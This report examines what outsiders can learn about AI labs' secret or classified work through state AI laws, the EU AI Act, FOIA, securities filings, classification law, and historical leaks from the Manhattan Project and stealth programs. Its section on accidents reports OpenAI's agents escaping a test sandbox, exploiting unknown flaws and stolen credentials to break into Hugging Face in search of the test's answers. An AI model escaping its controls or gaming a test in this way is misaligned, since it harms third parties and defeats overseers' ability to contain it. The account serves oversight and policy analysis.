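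The other is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lab with a dangerous secret model could stay silent about it, but it would take a legal risk by announcing that none of its models had crossed a danger threshold.

### New York and Illinois

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it closely in line with California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the same redactions as California's law and excludes lawful federal activity in the same words. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

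The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A commercial chatbot with customers there clearly qualifies, but a variant that a company trains in California and delivers to a classified network in Virginia may not. The act lists exceptions only for universities in the state and Empire AI, a research computing consortium, not for federal contracts. A developer with a secrecy clause in its contract could still redact its report, or argue in court that federal law overrides the state's.

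Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which the other two states do not require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as worded before final passage, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. To protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

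This arrangement would work well for trade secrets. It would not give an auditor access to a classified project, because only the federal government can grant a clearance or decide that the auditor has a need to know. The audit checks whether the company follows its own framework and the act's other transparency rules, but the auditor does not have to test the models. Illinois otherwise treats a model with both public and secret uses much as California does.

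The New York act and the Illinois bill both define a "person" to include companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so the Pentagon would not be a developer under either if it trained its own copy of a company's model on classified data. States also have very little power to regulate federal agencies. The company would still have to report on the original model, but nobody would have to report publicly on the version the military used.

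Firms that only host or license other companies' models have no duties as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A data center owner such as Brookfield would not have to publish anything about its tenant's models.

A lab can also avoid many of these duties without doing any classified work. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no product on sale. Unless it has more than $500 million in revenue from other sources, it does not have to publish a framework or report on its internal use of its models, however capable they become.

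### The EU's military exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that someone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The key word is "exclusively". A recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) confirms that the Act still covers a system with both a military and a civilian purpose. Selling Gemini to the Pentagon therefore does not reduce Google's duties under the Act for the Gemini it sells in Europe.

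The act does not cover a variant made only for a military customer. This exclusion makes little difference for a variant built for an American classified network, because a company that never offers it in Europe would have no obligations there anyway. The act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe to document the compute they used for training and give the figure to the AI Office on request. American law gives officials no such access. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public does not see the compute figures. A European regulator may therefore be able to learn how much compute an American lab used when American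 researchers can only estimate it from satellite pictures. If a lab stopped selling its best models abroad for security reasons, the regulator would lose access to the figures for those models.

Disclosure rules are weaker for companies' internal use of their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployment to disclose.

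### Public records requests

FOIA applies to records that a federal agency has created or obtained and still controls. It does not cover a private company's files, even if the government paid for the work. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data behind a federally funded diabetes study. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the private researchers had kept them, even though the agency had a right to ask for a copy.

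Government work therefore exposes more of a lab's activity to FOIA requests. When a lab signs a Pentagon contract, the contract, the emails about it and any test results the lab sends become agency records. The documents The Intercept obtained by suing would not have existed if the labs had turned the Pentagon down.

Agencies can withhold much of the information in these records. The first FOIA exemption covers properly classified information, and the third covers information that another statute protects, such as Restricted Data. The fourth covers confidential business information. Since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), an agency no longer has to show that releasing such information would substantially harm the company. The information qualifies if the company normally keeps it private, at least where the government promised confidentiality. AI labs keep most technical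 details private, so this exemption could cover nearly everything of interest to a rival or researcher.

Disclosure also depends on the type of contract. OpenAI's June 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. By statute, proposals, business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence for such an agreement are exempt from FOIA for five years. Material that the Pentagon received with a proposal in mid-2025 could therefore stay secret until mid-2030 without being classified.

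An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Outsiders can therefore read the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's contract but not the text beneath it. Judges can inspect withheld documents in private, though they rarely question a classification. For the most secret programs, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records.

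FOIA may cover more records at a national laboratory. Contractors run most of these laboratories, and their contracts often make the records of the work government property. Under Energy Department rules, such records are open to requests even when the contractor holds them. If a frontier lab did research under a similar contract, its own unclassified notes could be open to requests, unlike notes from work in its private offices.

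### What investors must learn

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts every year, less detailed accounts every quarter, and prompt notices of certain major events. It must also describe its main risks and explain changes in its costs and profits. It has no general duty to publish everything that might interest investors, but it must disclose what the rules require and must not mislead by stating only part of the truth.

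Securities law has two main exceptions for national security. Under rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies leave classified information out of their filings. The head of an agency responsible for national security, acting under presidential authority, can also issue a written directive that excuses a company from some duties to keep accurate books and accounting controls. The directive lasts one year unless the agency head renews it. Neither exception lets a company publish false profits.

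Northrop Grumman's B-21 bomber is a good example of how much can emerge under these rules. The aircraft is public, but the Air Force classifies much of its design and performance, and it has not published the full contract. In early 2023 Northrop warned investors that it might lose up to $1.2 billion on the first five batches of aircraft. It then recorded a pre-tax loss of $1.56 billion for the last quarter of 2023 and another of $477 million for the first quarter of 2025:

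$1.56 billion + $0.477 billion ≈ $2.04 billion

Northrop attributed much of the second loss to a change in its manufacturing process that would allow faster production. Outsiders could learn from the accounts that the early batches had fixed prices, that the bomber cost more to build than planned, and that the Air Force might want it sooner, but not what its range was or how well it evades radar.

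Investors learn less about a program when the government has not acknowledged it. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified program in its aeronautics business but could not say what it was building.

These losses became public because they were large for the companies concerned. The $477 million was about 5 percent of Northrop's sales in that quarter. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Google was worth at most $200 million over about two years, or $100 million a year, and Google's parent Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024:

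$100 million ÷ $350,000 million ≈ 0.03 percent

Alphabet could lose that entire contract without having to disclose it. But American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, and they count the entire federal government as one customer. The company may leave out the customer's name, but investors would probably guess it, so a lab that came to depend on military money would find that hard to hide.

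All of this applies only once a lab is on the stock market. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and must file regular reports once the SEC declares its registration effective. OpenAI, which has the best-documented classified contract, does not appear to have published a prospectus by that date. Until it does, outsiders have no comparable accounts for it.

### Laws that can make private research secret

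Executive Order 13526 normally does not cover a company's own research. It also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and from using classification to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that no existing law gives officials the power to classify privately funded AI research.

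Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to explicitly grant the government authority to classify AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and classifying AI research would surely be one. The Defense Production Act would be a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense. It might let the government demand information about large training runs, but it probably wouldn't let the government forbid a lab to publish a paper. Mark and Scher conclude that the authority is missing even though they favor restrictions on dangerous AI.

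Two older laws do apply to private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. It applies even to inventors who never took government money, and anyone who deliberately breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. In 1978, four private inventors in Seattle received one after they applied to patent a voice scrambler for radios. The government lifted it months later, after they had gone to the press.

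The act matters little for frontier AI because it applies only to patent applications, and a lab that treats its training methods as trade secrets doesn't file applications for them. The act could still discourage labs from patenting their methods, and outsiders would then lose the technical descriptions that patents contain.

Restricted Data is a much stronger category. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret even if a private researcher works it out at home. A new bomb design described by a chatbot would presumably also be Restricted Data.

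The rules on Restricted Data affect one narrow part of what outsiders can learn about a model's abilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude for knowledge about nuclear weapons, and in 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic published the filter's accuracy, about 96 percent in early tests, but could not publish detailed results on what Claude knows about building a bomb. The definition of Restricted Data does not cover general methods for training AI.

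The state secrets privilege limits what can come out in court. The government can refuse to produce evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, even if the case cannot continue without it. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a $4.8 billion contract for a stealth aircraft, and the builders claimed that the government had wrongly withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that judges could not resolve that claim without exposing secrets, so it left both sides roughly where they were before the lawsuit.

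Anthropic's lawsuit has been one of the best sources on military AI, partly because the two sides could openly discuss the contract terms in dispute. If a lab and the Pentagon went to court over a classified program, the state secrets privilege might keep most of the evidence out of the public file.

### Could the government classify AI research it did not pay for?

If Congress did give an agency the power to classify private AI research, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to be the main obstacle. Stopping someone from publishing is a "prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. Classifying research does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, so the constitutional question arises when the government tries to enforce the classification. It did this in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon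 Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

The government lost that case. Mark and Scher draw from it the rule that the government can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. That test comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined. The court's short joint opinion found only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Later judges have often used Stewart's words, but the Supreme Court could choose a looser test for AI.

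The closest precedent for privately produced research is a 1979 case in which a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge acted under the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

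Mark and Scher think an AI lab would have a better case than the magazine. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs had already been demonstrated, but when the paper appeared in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. This argument weakened in 2026, when models escaped their developers' controls and GPT-6 Cyber found dozens of serious flaws in a widely used browser. Even so, the government would have to show that publishing a particular paper would cause immediate and irreparable harm, which is much harder than showing that powerful models are dangerous.

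The protection may also depend on what the lab wants to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a license before he could publish an encryption program. A trial court and then an appeals panel sided with him, treating code that people read as speech. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it does not bind other judges. Mark and Scher infer from the case that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss. They doubt that it protects model weights, because people don't communicate ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers. They also expect courts to give commercial research less protection than academic work.

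Mark and Scher believe courts would accept a licensing system for new models if it had clear standards, quick decisions, court review, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack when it upheld limits on teaching peaceful skills to terrorist groups. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could block a model's release more easily than a paper about it. For outside observers, a blocked release could be worse than a blocked paper, because trying a lab's models themselves is their best way to learn what the lab can do.

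A deeper weakness is that the First Amendment protects people who want to speak. Frontier labs already keep their best methods from competitors, and a lab that accepts secrecy in return for a contract will not sue to escape it. Its employees could not easily sue either. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a memoir he had published without the review he had promised to undergo, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information. The Constitution makes it difficult for the government to force secrecy on a lab, but it gives the public no right to information the lab has agreed to withhold.

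### Which duties fall away at each step

The table shows how these laws apply at each of the six steps of involvement for a lab that sells a model to the public, earns more than $500 million a year and is listed on a stock exchange.

| Step | State AI laws | EU AI Act | FOIA | Securities filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unclassified sales | All duties remain | All duties remain | Creates agency records | All duties remain |
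| 2. Existing model on a classified network | Report on the model remains; lawful military use drops out | Civilian model remains covered | Creates records, partly blacked out | Classified details drop out; large losses remain |
| 3. Variant for classified use | Report may be due, but a contract or redactions can remove it | No duties if use is exclusively military | Creates records, heavily blacked out | As for step 2 |
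| 4. Weights or training on a government machine | Covers training by the company, but not by the government | As for step 3 | Creates records, largely exempt | As for step 2 |
| 5. Private data center on federal land | All duties remain for the lab; the site's owner has none | All duties remain | Creates records such as leases | All duties remain |
| 6. Classified frontier research | No public report unless the lab deploys the model; duties on internal use remain unless a contract overrides them | No duties for research before release | Mostly exempt | As for step 2 |

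The biggest legal change comes between the second and third steps, when the military moves from the model everyone else uses to its own variant. Before that, the developer has to publish nearly as much as it would without the Pentagon's business, but afterward outsiders depend on what the developer and the Pentagon have agreed to let them see.

Moving to federal land changes much less. On some federal property, known as enclaves, state laws passed after the government acquired the land generally do not apply, so a tenant might argue that it is exempt from the state AI laws. That argument would probably fail for a commercial model, because the lab would still be selling it to customers in California and New York.

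A lab doing classified research would still have some formal disclosure duties. California would still expect regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and SB 53 lets companies redact only the documents they publish, not those they send to the state. But state officials without clearances could not lawfully receive classified details, and a federal contract could forbid the lab to send them. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not see them even if the state received them in full.

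## What staff, publications and accidents reveal about secret programs

Besides legally required disclosures, outsiders have learned about secret programs from unintended clues, such as a gap in a scientific journal, an aircraft crash or a talkative construction worker. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, left many such clues. Most showed that a large secret project existed, but very few showed how far it had got.

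### The gap in the physics journals

Mark and Scher recount that Leo Szilard and some of his fellow physicists chose to begin withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940 because they feared that Germany would use the results to build a bomb. The papers did not appear in print until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for new work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). He concluded that the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

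Flyorov was right that these countries had projects, but he could not learn from the journals how advanced each one was. The German project began to stall that same year and was effectively finished by 1943, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Flyorov later joined a Soviet mission to Germany, which found that the Germans had not got very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The lack of publications had looked the same for an American project three years away from a working bomb as for a German one that never got a reactor running.

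Silence can also have causes unrelated to a secret program. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, cites a Soviet account that Americans did not respond to Flyorov's 1940 discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Their silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The blogger points out that Americans had another reason not to reply, since Stalin had a pact with Hitler at the time.

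The letter may not have mattered much. Linda Hall Library credits it with persuading Stalin, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether he saw it. Soviet spies had been reporting on foreign bomb research since the autumn of 1941. By September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, was working through 3,000 pages of new material on the subject. This espionage did reveal progress. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, estimate that it saved the Soviet Union about a year.

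The Americans didn't realize how much information about the Manhattan Project Soviet agents had obtained. In 1944 they claimed in the project's internal history that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). That October, a Soviet security chief described to a colleague what his agents had supplied on the American work in 1942 and 1943 (Merkulov, 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*). A rival state could therefore observe the project fairly well, even though it was hidden from most of Congress.

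Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that the project existed, but nobody could infer its method, so withholding them still protected one important result. American measurements had shown that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the wrong answer from similar measurements and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher quote an Oak Ridge historian who thinks the German program might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American figures.

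### Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Kodak's film

The Army enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, on about 59,000 acres of Tennessee. By 1945 some 75,000 people lived there, and the site's demand for electricity peaked at roughly 300 megawatts. A popular claim has it using a seventh of all American electricity. The country generated about 270,000 gigawatt-hours that year, so the true share was much smaller:

270,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 31 GW on average

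0.3 GW ÷ 31 GW ≈ 1 percent

People near Oak Ridge saw trains bring in enormous quantities of material and almost nothing leave. They could tell that the government was making something important, but little came out because the product was so small. The Hiroshima bomb contained only about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Even an analyst who knew the site's purpose and exact power demand would have needed to know how efficiently the plants worked to estimate when a bomb would be ready. Satellites now make a site of that size much easier to find, but an analyst who measures an AI data center's power would still need to know how efficiently the lab uses it to judge how capable the model is.

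Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was smaller but attracted more gossip. On March 13, 1944, the *Cleveland Press* printed a story about it by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article and checks its claims. Raper named the site and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave a plausible size, relayed reports of large explosions, and noted that workers handled only part of each job. His guesses about the site's purpose were mostly wrong, including chemical weapons and a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. He also mentioned a rumor about new explosives, which was close.

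The project's security officers thought they could not have prevented the story. Thousands of local construction workers had been on the site, and staff shopped in town. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Axis powers seem to have made little use of the article.

The official history of the atomic bomb project counts more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of these leaks were careless talk. Investigators traced several sermons about the power of uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. According to a first-hand account in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, a radio program that discussed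 atomic explosions got its information from a scientist outside the project, who had apparently picked up hints from project staff in his city.

According to Gizmodo, censors tried to contain such reports in 1943 by asking editors not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or certain elements, including uranium and plutonium. But the request also gave every newspaper in the country a list of the subjects that mattered.

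About 130,000 people worked on the bomb, and History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. But most of them did not know what they were making, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Henry Smyth, a physicist who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. An outsider could have questioned dozens of employees and still learned nothing about when the first bomb was likely to be ready.

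Physical evidence of a test would have been much more informative. Soon after Hiroshima, Kodak found spots on film it had packed in new cardboard. J. H. Webb, a Kodak scientist, found that the contamination gave off beta radiation but no alpha radiation, which ruled out natural sources such as radium. He correctly concluded that it came from a nuclear explosion inside the United States. Fallout from the first bomb test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, had reached the river water used by an Indiana paper mill. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* adds that Webb waited until 1949 to publish because the matter was sensitive.

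Webb's inference was the most accurate of these, and it was about how far the program had progressed, since only a working device explodes. But it came too late to warn anyone, and he kept it from the public for four years. In 1949 the US government deliberately used the same principle to detect the first Soviet test, from debris caught in aircraft filters. American intelligence had long known that the Soviet project existed, but had thought a first bomb most likely in mid-1953.

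### Lockheed's stealth aircraft

A later program run by a private contractor followed the same pattern. Lockheed began developing the F-117, an attack aircraft that radar could hardly detect, under a secret Air Force contract in 1978. The aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Lockheed was a listed company throughout, but its investors could not work out the aircraft's design from its accounts, just as Northrop's investors later could not work out the B-21's design from the losses on that program.

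Outsiders knew quite early that a secret stealth program existed. The defense secretary confirmed in 1980 that the United States had developed stealth technology, and reporters soon wrote about a secret fighter. In 1986 the toy maker Testor sold a plastic model of the "F-19 stealth fighter". The name was wrong, and the model had smooth, curved surfaces, whereas the real aircraft had flat panels. A member of Congress complained that toy shops were selling a model of an aircraft he was not allowed to see.

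That July an F-117 crashed in a national forest near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot and starting a fire. The Air Force sealed off the area and refused to identify the aircraft, but reporters correctly guessed that it was the stealth fighter. The crash was some evidence of the program's progress as well as its existence, because it showed that pilots were already flying the aircraft outside the test ranges. The public learned of the crash because the aircraft had to fly over land that the Air Force did not control.

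### What a cleared AI researcher can still say

The Manhattan Project's historians thought that patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers did more than the threat of punishment to keep workers quiet. These motives may be weaker at AI labs, where many employees openly oppose military work and others are foreign citizens. Cleared AI researchers might therefore leak more than wartime physicists did, although the legal system they face is much more developed than it was in 1943.

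Employees with clearances may not discuss classified information with their families or with uncleared members of the company's board. They may not even confirm a classified fact that a newspaper has already printed. They can still give opinions and discuss what they learned from unclassified work. But many defense contracts also forbid the company to release unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval, so a company may tell its engineers to say nothing.

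In prepublication review, the government checks a text for classified information before the author shows it to anyone without a clearance. People with access to compartmented intelligence agree for life to submit their writing for this review, which can cover speeches, blog posts and novels as well as memoirs. Reviewers may demand that authors remove classified facts, but they aren't supposed to remove criticism or embarrassing material. Five former officials challenged the system as vague and slow, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

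Suppose a researcher has tested both the public version of ChatGPT and a classified variant, and wants to publish an article on how well AI models plan cyberattacks. She can describe the public tests, but if her conclusions also rest on the classified ones, she has to submit the article for review before publishing it. Review can take weeks or months, and the developer may have released another model by then, so she may well decide not to write the article.

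Several routes remain for an employee who discovers wrongdoing:

- Federal law (10 U.S.C. 4701) protects employees of defense contractors who report lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial danger to public safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress, certain other officials or a responsible manager at the company.
- Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees.
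- California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to a reporter or an uncleared state official, so the state law helps least with the most secret projects. Under the federal laws, employees can complain to people who have the power to act, but the public may never hear of the complaint.

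Officials can also block a complaint, at least for a time. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported concerns about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not pass it to Congress by the deadline. Congress eventually received it because the inspector general, an independent official, was willing to tell Congress that it existed. The government released the complaint a few weeks later under heavy political pressure.

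### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI staff without security clearances have been much freer to speak. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 within two days. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

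The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Some added personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that could surpass the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse. These accounts of progress come from people who have seen unreleased models, and outsiders could compare them across competing companies.

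It is also vague, since nobody gave a date for automated research or a test result for an unreleased model. The letter was not a leak, either. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Companies benefit when people believe their technology is powerful, so a claim their managers endorse is weaker evidence than one an employee makes at some personal risk.

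The signatories' disagreements are therefore useful, because a company statement would probably have left out such doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

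Cleared employees could have signed this letter, because a general opinion about the pace of AI isn't classified. Zhao's comment would be harder to make if the models he had in mind were part of a classified program. Staff at different companies would also find it harder to share what they know. In early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI labs to drop their limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported their argument that the tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand". That letter, like the one Google employees later sent to Sundar Pichai, depended on staff knowing roughly what their employers were negotiating.

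### Missing papers and cleared job postings

Flyorov's method would work badly on AI labs. In 1940 physicists normally published their results quickly, so a sudden silence was strange. AI labs are already secretive, and one that stops publishing on a subject may simply have found something profitable.

A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a lab's work on some subject has become classified, and that a classified program would cause silence 90 percent of the time. If commercial secrecy alone would cause the same silence 60 percent of the time, the chance of a classified program after an outsider notices the silence is:

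(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7 percent

If silence would otherwise occur only 5 percent of the time, as might have been true of physics in 1940, the same formula gives about 49 percent. The inputs are guesses, but the result depends heavily on the normal rate of publication.

It would be more telling if academics and several competing labs all stopped publishing on one narrow subject within a few months, since universities have little commercial reason to keep quiet. The evidence would be stronger still if the same researchers also stopped attending conferences. Even then, an observer would know only that someone considered the subject sensitive. The work could be far advanced, or it could be failing, as the German project was.

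Security clearances take months to obtain, so companies often advertise jobs for people who already have one. These postings may list the clearance level, city and required skills. A sudden increase in them would suggest that a lab was expanding its classified business and might show which agency it served.

A company needs cleared engineers even to install an ordinary model on a classified network, so job postings that require a security clearance would not show that a lab had moved its main research into secret facilities. The job description matters more than the number of postings. An advertisement for someone to help officers use a model fits ordinary classified deployment, while one for a cleared researcher to design the largest training runs would be a much better sign of classified frontier research. A lab could also avoid advertising by getting clearances for staff it already employs,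 but foreign colleagues, most of whom cannot get an American clearance, would still notice that those staff had stopped coming to meetings.

### Accidents that reach outsiders

Accidents can reveal abilities that a lab has not yet announced. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed a break-in to its systems. Early reports, such as *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026), attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

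According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment with almost no outside access. The only opening was a server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of the answers to their test.

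Outsiders thus learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). They also learned what it could do together with GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI reduced its refusals. As with Kodak's film, the attack left evidence of progress with a company outside the project. But Hugging Face could not identify the lab by itself, and OpenAI did not name the unreleased model or say how much more capable it was.

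An air-gapped site would have no server leading to the internet, so this particular attack could not happen there. Other accidents could still become known:

| Event at an air-gapped site | What outsiders might notice | What they could learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or cooling failure | Smoke, emergency crews, a drop in power demand | Almost nothing |
| Agent escapes its test but stays on the network | Nothing, unless an insider talks | Nothing |
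| Someone carries infected software out on a laptop or drive | Strange behavior on other computers | Possibly a good deal about its hacking ability |
| Thief copies the weights | Copies for sale, or a rival's sudden improvement | Nearly everything, if the copy becomes public |
| Model contributes to a mistaken strike | Victims and damage | Very little, because a person could have made the same mistake |

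Stuxnet is a precedent for the third case. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. It also spread to computers elsewhere. A small security company in Belarus found it in 2010 while helping a customer in Iran. Researchers in several countries then worked out what it was designed to attack, which they could do because they had the code. Someone who saw only the effects of a classified AI model would have much less to study.

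The second case is the most worrying. An agent that broke out of its test on a classified network would show the same ability and disregard for its limits as OpenAI's agents did. The air gap might keep it from harming anyone outside, but outsiders would also lose the warning. Cleared staff could report the breakout internally or to an inspector general, and officials would decide whether anyone else needed to know.

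Private labs have not been very forthcoming about accidents either. Hugging Face made the July attack public, and OpenAI confirmed its role only after days of speculation. OpenAI might have disclosed the attack without any pressure, but outsiders cannot tell because Hugging Face disclosed it first. An intrusion into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, became public only in September 2026. Outsiders cannot know how many similar events caused no visible damage and stayed private.

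Private labs are therefore not as much easier to observe than classified sites as they first appear, because in both cases outsiders depend mainly on someone who is free to speak. But a commercial lab's model can harm another company, which has customers to warn and no duty to protect the lab's secrets. If an accident stays inside an air-gapped site, everyone who knows about it has probably signed a nondisclosure agreement.

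## How a lab on government premises could be checked

If everyone who works at a sealed site has promised to keep quiet, outsiders depend on people who have a right to inspect it. These could be lawmakers, inspectors general, government testers, hired evaluators or even a rival country's inspectors. Limits on what they may tell others afterwards are often a bigger obstacle than getting access.

### Congress, inspectors general and test offices

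Members of Congress are entitled by their office to see classified information without a clearance, but their aides need one. Committees can subpoena witnesses and refuse to fund a program. But only a few senior members are told about the most secret programs, and they can rarely repeat what they learn. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be stunned by the government's secret interpretation of a surveillance law. They could not reveal that interpretation, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the documents. A senator alarmed by a classified AI project would face much the same limits on what they could tell the public.

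Lawmakers can give the public more detail about events already known. On September 30, 2026, METR posted its president's written testimony to the Senate on the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years.

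Inspectors general audit and investigate their own departments. They can hold clearances, and they often publish at least part of their findings. In January 2022, for example, the Defense Department's inspector general published an evaluation of how officials managed the Project Maven contracts. The Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry that touches on secret plans or operations, but must then tell Congress why. The inspectors' independence also depends on job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

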